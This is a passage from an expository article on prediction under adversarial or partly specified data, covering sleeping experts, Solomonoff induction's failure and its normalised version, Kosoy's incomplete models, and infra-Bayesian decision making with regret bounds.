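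We can avoid this by allowing rules, known in online learning as "sleeping experts", that make no prediction at some places. Suppose we replace the second hypothesis with a rule that predicts 0 at even places and nothing at odd ones. Wherever the rule makes no prediction, we treat it as agreeing with the combined forecast, so its weight doesn't change. The forecasts for a 0 at the first four even places are now 75, 83, 90 and 94 percent, whatever the odd bits are. If a rule starts with weight $w$ and is always right when it predicts, the combined forecast's total log loss at those places is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, which is one bit here.

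A program can run this method on any computable list of total rules, as long as it can determine when each rule makes a prediction. Some computable predictors therefore learn the even bits, even though the opponent makes all their guesses about the odd bits wrong.

### Why Solomonoff induction can fail

Solomonoff's predictor $U$, the universal semimeasure, gives positive weight to the hypothesis that the odd bits are fair coin tosses and the even bits are 0. This is enough for $U$ to learn that the even bits are 0, even if the opponent always writes the odd bit to which $U$ gives the lower probability. Suppose the hypothesis has weight $2^{-20}$. Then $U$ can lose at most 20 bits more than the hypothesis, which loses one bit at each odd place and none at the even places. The opponent's choices make $U$ lose at least one bit at each odd place, so its total loss at the even places is at most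 20 bits.

The opponent can therefore spoil the even predictions only by letting $U$ do better on some of the odd bits. Lattimore and colleagues show how this can work. Their proof uses $U$'s missing probability, which belongs to programs that write the data so far and then output nothing more. We can read it as the probability that the data end there.

The first step is to find a string after which $U$ assigns probability close to 1 to the data ending. For a chosen number $k$, a program starts with the empty string and approximates $U$ from below. Whenever it finds that adding some bit would give a string with probability above $2^{-k}$, it adds the other bit instead. Each step discards more than $2^{-k}$ of the probability, so the program stops finding such bits after fewer than $2^k$ steps.

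Let $z$ be the final string. Both $U(z0)$ and $U(z1)$ are at most $2^{-k}$. But $U(z)$ is much larger, because a program that contains only $k$ and these instructions writes $z$ and then searches forever. Describing $k$ takes about $2\log_2 k$ bits at most, so $U(z)$ is at least of order $1/k^2$. The probability that any further bit follows $z$ is therefore at most of order

$$k^2\,2^{1-k}.$$

For $k=100$ this is about $10^{-26}$, apart from a constant factor.

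Lattimore and colleagues join suitable strings of this kind into an infinite sequence on which $U$ repeatedly assigns probability close to 1 to the data being about to end. They then write each bit twice, so every even bit copies the odd bit before it. Putting a 0 after each bit instead works the same way. Each program that writes the first $n$ bits of the original sequence and gets stuck has a slightly longer version that inserts the 0s and gets stuck just before the next even bit. Infinitely often, these longer programs have at least a fixed share of $U$'s probability, so the probability of the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

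The failure is less serious than it seems, because $U$ gives a 1 little probability at these places. For example, it might give probability 0.3 to a 0, 0.001 to a 1 and 0.699 to the data ending. Solomonoff also defined a normalised version, which divides each bit's probability by the sum of the probabilities of 0 and 1. It would give the 0 a probability of $0.3/0.301$, or 99.7 percent.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised version learns every pattern of this kind. The pattern can be any total computable rule that, after each string, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If the rule is always right on the true sequence and makes infinitely many predictions, the normalised probability of the correct bit at those places converges to 1, even if the other bits are incomputable.

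The proof bounds the total probability of the programs that fit the data up to some even place and then wrongly write a 1. Since a program can check the rule, we can modify each of these programs to halt at its first error, so that it prints a single finite string. Changing the last bit of a finite string hardly affects the length of its shortest program, so these programs have about as much total probability as the programs that print the correct string and halt. By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, unpublished at the time, the share of $U$'s probability that comes from programs that print one finite string and halt tends to zero along any infinite sequence. The probability of a 1 at the even places therefore tends to zero relative to that of a 0.

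This proof doesn't show how quickly the normalised version learns. Its predictions, like those of $U$, are limit-computable but not computable.

### Hypotheses that leave some bits open

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) replaces each hypothesis with an incomplete model, which is a convex set of probability measures. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. In our example, the model is the set of all measures under which every even bit is certain to be 0. One member makes the odd bits coin tosses, and another puts all its probability on the opponent's actual sequence. We don't assign probabilities to the members, and this kind of uncertainty is called Knightian uncertainty.

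An incomplete model can also restrict probabilities without specifying them exactly. Kosoy's example is a sensor with three possible readings, each with a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. This model describes any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30 percent of the time.

Kosoy's theorem says that for any countable collection of incomplete models, some forecaster converges to every true model in the collection. After $n$ bits, let $F_n$ be its forecast for the entire future and $M_n$ the model updated on the same data. If the true measure belongs to the model, then with probability 1

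$$d_n(F_n,M_n)\to 0,$$

where $d_n$ is the distance from the forecast to the nearest measure in the updated model.

This distance, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance, compares the expected values that two measures give to quantities that change little between similar sequences. Two sequences are similar if they agree for a long time before they first differ. Kosoy resets the scale at every step, so that a difference in the next bit always counts fully. Otherwise, any two forecasts that fit a long record would be close simply because they agree about the past.

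In our example, the forecaster's probability that the next even bit is 0 converges to 1, and so does its probability that the even bit any fixed number of places ahead is 0. The theorem doesn't imply that the forecaster becomes confident that all future even bits will be 0.

Like the proof for logical induction, this proof uses gamblers who bet against the forecasts. For each incomplete model, some gamblers profit if the model is true and the forecasts fail to approach it. In our example, a gambler can bet on 0 at even places whenever the forecast probability of 0 is too low, and never bet on odd bits. The forecaster chooses its probabilities so that the gamblers together cannot gain, whatever the bits turn out to be. Each gambler's total profit is therefore limited, so the forecast probability of 0 at even places must approach 1. This holds even if the opponent sees each forecast before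 choosing the odd bit.

Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem to show that the forecaster exists, but does not address how hard it would be to compute. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Kosoy notes that sleeping experts are enough if we only want to predict the next bit in examples like this one. Incomplete models also cover rules that restrict the next observation without giving it exact probabilities.

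### A limit on the number of errors

The argument for sleeping experts suggests a way to bound Solomonoff induction's errors, but it requires a hypothesis that predicts 0 at even places and copies the predictor's own probabilities at odd places. $U$'s class contains no such hypothesis. If it did, $U$'s total loss at the even places would be bounded, which the failure described above rules out.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that the hypothesis becomes available if every machine can use a reflective oracle. The predictor and the hypothesis then have the same loss at every odd place, and the hypothesis loses nothing at the even places. If the hypothesis has weight $2^{-20}$, the predictor loses at most 20 bits in total at the even places, so it can give a 1 a probability above 10 percent at no more than 131 of them.

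Kusum's theorem covers any incomplete model that sets computable lower and upper limits on the probability of a 1 after each string. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the predictor's probability at step $t$ to the allowed range. If the true measure respects the limits, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_t^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,(K+C),$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the limits and $C$ is a constant. If $K+C$ is 20 bits, the expected sum is at most about 6.9.

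This theorem also covers patterns that involve chance, such as even bits that are 1 with probability 0.7 regardless of the earlier bits. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether normalised Solomonoff induction learns such patterns. Kusum answers this for the reflective version but leaves the original question open. No program can run the reflective version, because it needs the oracle.

### From forecasts to decisions

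An agent that knows only that the even bits are 0 cannot calculate the expected reward of a bet on an odd bit. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, gives it a way to choose. They introduced the theory under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The agent evaluates each action $a$ by its lowest expected reward over all the measures in the model $M$, and takes the action for which this is highest:

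$$\max_a\ \min_{\mu\in M}\ \mathbb{E}_\mu[\text{reward from } a].$$

Suppose the agent can make two bets before the next pair of bits. The first gains 1 if the even bit is 0 and loses 1 otherwise. The second gains 3 if the odd bit is 1 and loses 1 if it is 0.

| Choice | Gain if the odd bit is 1 | Gain if the odd bit is 0 | Worst case | Average if the odd bit is a fair coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
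| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even bit only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd bit only | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The infra-Bayesian agent bets only on the even bit and gains 1. An agent that treats the odd bit as a fair coin toss takes both bets and expects to gain 2, but an opponent who knows this writes 0 for the odd bit, so the agent gains nothing overall. If the infra-Bayesian agent could also bet on the odd bit being 0, again gaining 3 or losing 1, it would make both odd bets, because together they gain 2 whichever bit appears.

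Using the worst case causes a difficulty when an agent learns something between making a plan and acting. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate it with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin land and says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two payment schemes applies:

- Under the first scheme, it gains 1 for naming the side that came up, and 0 otherwise.
- Under the second, it gains 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gains 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

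Before the toss, a plan of always saying "tails" guarantees an average of 0.5, while naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25. But once the coin has landed heads, either answer could gain nothing, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the better plan. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by storing the expected reward from the outcome that did not occur. Since the agent would have said "tails" after tails, that reward is 0.5 under the first scheme and 0.25 under the second. With these amounts included, saying "tails" again guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" only 0.25.

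### How quickly can such an agent learn?

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that acts for $T$ rounds and considers a class of incomplete models. A model gives each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round, the environment may choose any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on what has happened so far. The agent's regret against a true model is the reward that the model guarantees to the best action over $T$ rounds, minus the agent's expected total reward. If each round is a pair of bits, the model for our example guarantees the gain from betting only on the even bit, so the regret is what the agent loses before it learns to do this.

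The agent gets its forecasts from a simulated prediction market in which each model has its own bettor. For a class of $N$ models, the total squared Hellinger distance between the forecasts and a true model is at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a thousand models and $\delta=0.01$, this bound is about 12.2, however many rounds there are.

Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. Suppose a true model implies that some action earns an average reward of at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the agent keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the model but could lead the agent to choose the wrong action. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecast reward is too high. This keeps the total overestimate to order $\sqrt T$.

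They also prove upper and lower bounds on regret for general classes of models. The bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine when an agent can keep its regret below $T^c$ for some $c < 1$, provided that its forecasting errors also grow slowly enough. For tasks with finitely many states, where the environment may choose among several allowed transitions after each action, the regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound was of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, leaving out the other factors, the new bound is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000.

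The forecasting method is computable for finite classes of models and outcomes, but Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for these tasks is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can also achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. Since the agent chooses its actions by their worst case, this result mainly shows that the method can be implemented, not that it would do better in ordinary environments.

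### Is the worst case too cautious?

In the example, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up an average gain of 1 per pair if the odd bits are fair coin tosses. Diffractor and Vanessa reply that the worst case is only a guarantee, and that an agent that faces no adversary will do better. But this agent never bets on the odd bit, so it gains exactly 1 per pair no matter how the odd bits are chosen.

Appel and Kosoy have a stronger reply. Several incomplete models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them must do about as well as the best guarantee given by any true model. Suppose the odd bits are 1 with probability at least 0.4, and the class includes a model with both this restriction and the one about even bits. The bet on the odd bit then gains at least $3\times0.4-0.6=0.6$ on average, so the agent must learn to make both bets, which together guarantee 1.6. This answers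 the objection only if the class contains such a model.

Appel and Kosoy also use a less demanding standard than the usual one, which compares the agent with the best fixed course of action in hindsight. They chose it because, for some tasks of the kind they study, regret against the usual standard must grow exponentially with episode length.

### What if no partial description is exactly true?

The guarantees still require the class to contain a true model, but that model can be incomplete, so Kosoy calls the setting "partially realizable". An agent whose world contains predictors like itself cannot satisfy ordinary realizability, which requires a complete true hypothesis. A partial description is much easier to include. For example, a few instructions are enough to specify that the even bits are 0, however complicated the opponent's choices are.

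But the opponent may be able to write a 1 at one even place in a thousand, in which case the original model, where every even bit is 0, is false. A weaker model, where each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.99, is also false if the opponent chooses the exceptions deliberately, because the probability of a 0 at those places is zero.

Under log loss, a guarantee holds despite these exceptions. Suppose a rule gives each even bit probability 0.999 of being 0 and makes no prediction at odd places. Over a million even bits with a thousand exceptions, its total loss is about 11,400 bits, or 0.011 bits per even bit. A sleeping-experts method that gives this rule weight $2^{-20}$ loses at most 20 bits more than the rule on the even bits, wherever the opponent puts the exceptions. The same holds for Kusum's predictor.

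### Where the diagonal argument still applies

The opponent can still make a total predictor wrong about every odd bit. This does not contradict a guarantee about the even bits, because the incomplete model allows any odd bits. If the opponent also tries to defeat the even predictions, by writing a 1 whenever the predictor guesses 0, the model becomes false and the guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that the even bits follow the pattern.

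The argument shows that no computable predictor can learn every pattern that a total computable rule can describe. For any total computable predictor, we can build a sequence by putting a 0 at every odd place and applying the diagonal construction at the even places. The even bits then follow a total computable rule, but the predictor gets all of them wrong. A computable predictor can learn all the patterns on a computable list, which might include "every even bit is 0". Normalised Solomonoff induction and Kusum's predictor learn every pattern that a total computable rule can describe, so neither is computable.
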